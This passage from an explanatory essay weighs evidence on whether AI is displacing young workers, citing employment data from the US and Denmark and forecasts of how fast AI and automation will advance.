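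The losses are narrower than the replacement argument suggests. In the occupations where young people's employment fell, experienced workers, who also do cognitive work, kept their jobs. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, notes that software developers' share of all US jobs has risen over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists young software developers among the workers whose employment has declined notably. AI may therefore be doing some of the work that firms used to give to beginners while making experienced developers more useful.

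None of these data include test scores, so they can't show whether AI has displaced less able workers before abler ones. Age is a poor substitute for test scores, because beginners lack experience rather than ability, and many of those missing out on jobs have degrees.

The evidence also bears on the argument's fifth step, that displaced people will find no other work that pays enough to live on. So far, most of the young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI seem to find other work. The graduates in the Census Bureau's study lost 13% of their earnings, a serious pay cut at the start of a career but far less than losing a livelihood. Young people could still move into less exposed occupations that were growing.

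### Slow organisations or new abilities

The effects on employment may be small because organisations change slowly. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its abilities. This fits what happened in Denmark, where chatbots spread through workplaces within two years and work changed, but hours and pay did not.

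Berger also expects change to take "years and probably decades", though it may be fast in particular occupations. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–2013 that lasts longer. He advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

Another explanation is that AI able to replace people has only just arrived. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, rose steeply during 2026. The payroll data stop in June 2026 and the Danish data in 2024, so neither can show what firms will do with the newest systems.

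In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

If capable AI arrived only recently, most of the gap that opened among young workers from 2023 onwards must have other causes, unless employers cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. The gap has also not been growing faster over time. It grew by about half a point a month from November 2022 to July 2025 and slightly more slowly over the next eleven months, even though AI agents improved enormously in that time. This is easier to explain if organisations adapt slowly than if hiring directly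 follows what AI can do.

AI has displaced workers more slowly than some forecasts predicted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected it to have displaced more people by now. Amodei warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs by about 2030. It is too early to judge that warning, but the 11% fall among young workers in exposed occupations is far short of half.

Forecasts of full automation differ by more than a decade. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026 ("AI researchers debate what we should do next"), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would rapidly improve itself and become better than any human expert. Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely to come before 2040 as after it. Someone who left university at 22 in 2026 would be 36 in 2040.
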